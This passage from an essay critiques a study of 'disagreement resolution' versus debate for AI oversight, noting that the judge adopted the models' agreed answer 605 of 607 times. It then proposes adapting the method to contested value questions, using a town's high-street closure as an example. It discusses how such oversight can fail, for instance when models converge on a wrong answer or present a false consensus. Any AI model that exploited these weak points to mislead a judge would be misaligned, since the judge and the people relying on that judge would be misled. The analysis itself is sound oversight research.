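The 12.9-point advantage over debate partly reflects how badly debate did. Since one of the two models was always right, a judge picking between their answers at random would have been right half the time. Most of the advantage also came from one pair of models. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 21.3 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2, but by only 4.3 with GPT-4o and Claude. With stronger judges, debate did slightly better than disagreement resolution.

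The judge contributed very little to the result. The models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one judge that was checked more closely adopted their shared answer 605 times out of 607. The 62.1% therefore mostly measures how often two models agree on the correct answer without the judge's help. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably, but debate is largely meant for situations where nobody can safely assume this. They also warn that two models can agree on a wrong answer.

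All 620 questions also had known answers, so the experiment didn't test disagreements over values. There is still a good argument for looking for the crux of a contested question instead of declaring a winner. In the town deciding whether to close its high street to cars, a search for the crux might show that the two sides accept the same figures and differ only over how much accidents and lost trade should count. Both sides could check whether that description is fair, and they might agree on it without agreeing on the closure. If the search instead showed that they disagreed about the number of accidents, better evidence could settle the matter.

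The method would need changes for this purpose. It encourages the models to converge, which is sensible when one answer is right. But in the high street example, two models with similar leanings might quickly agree on closure, and the judge would see a consensus that doesn't exist among the residents. A version for contested questions would have to let the models stop when they reach the crux of the disagreement and report it. Researchers could then test it by asking people on each side whether the report describes their position correctly. The town would still have to decide, but it would know whether the disagreement was about facts or priorities.
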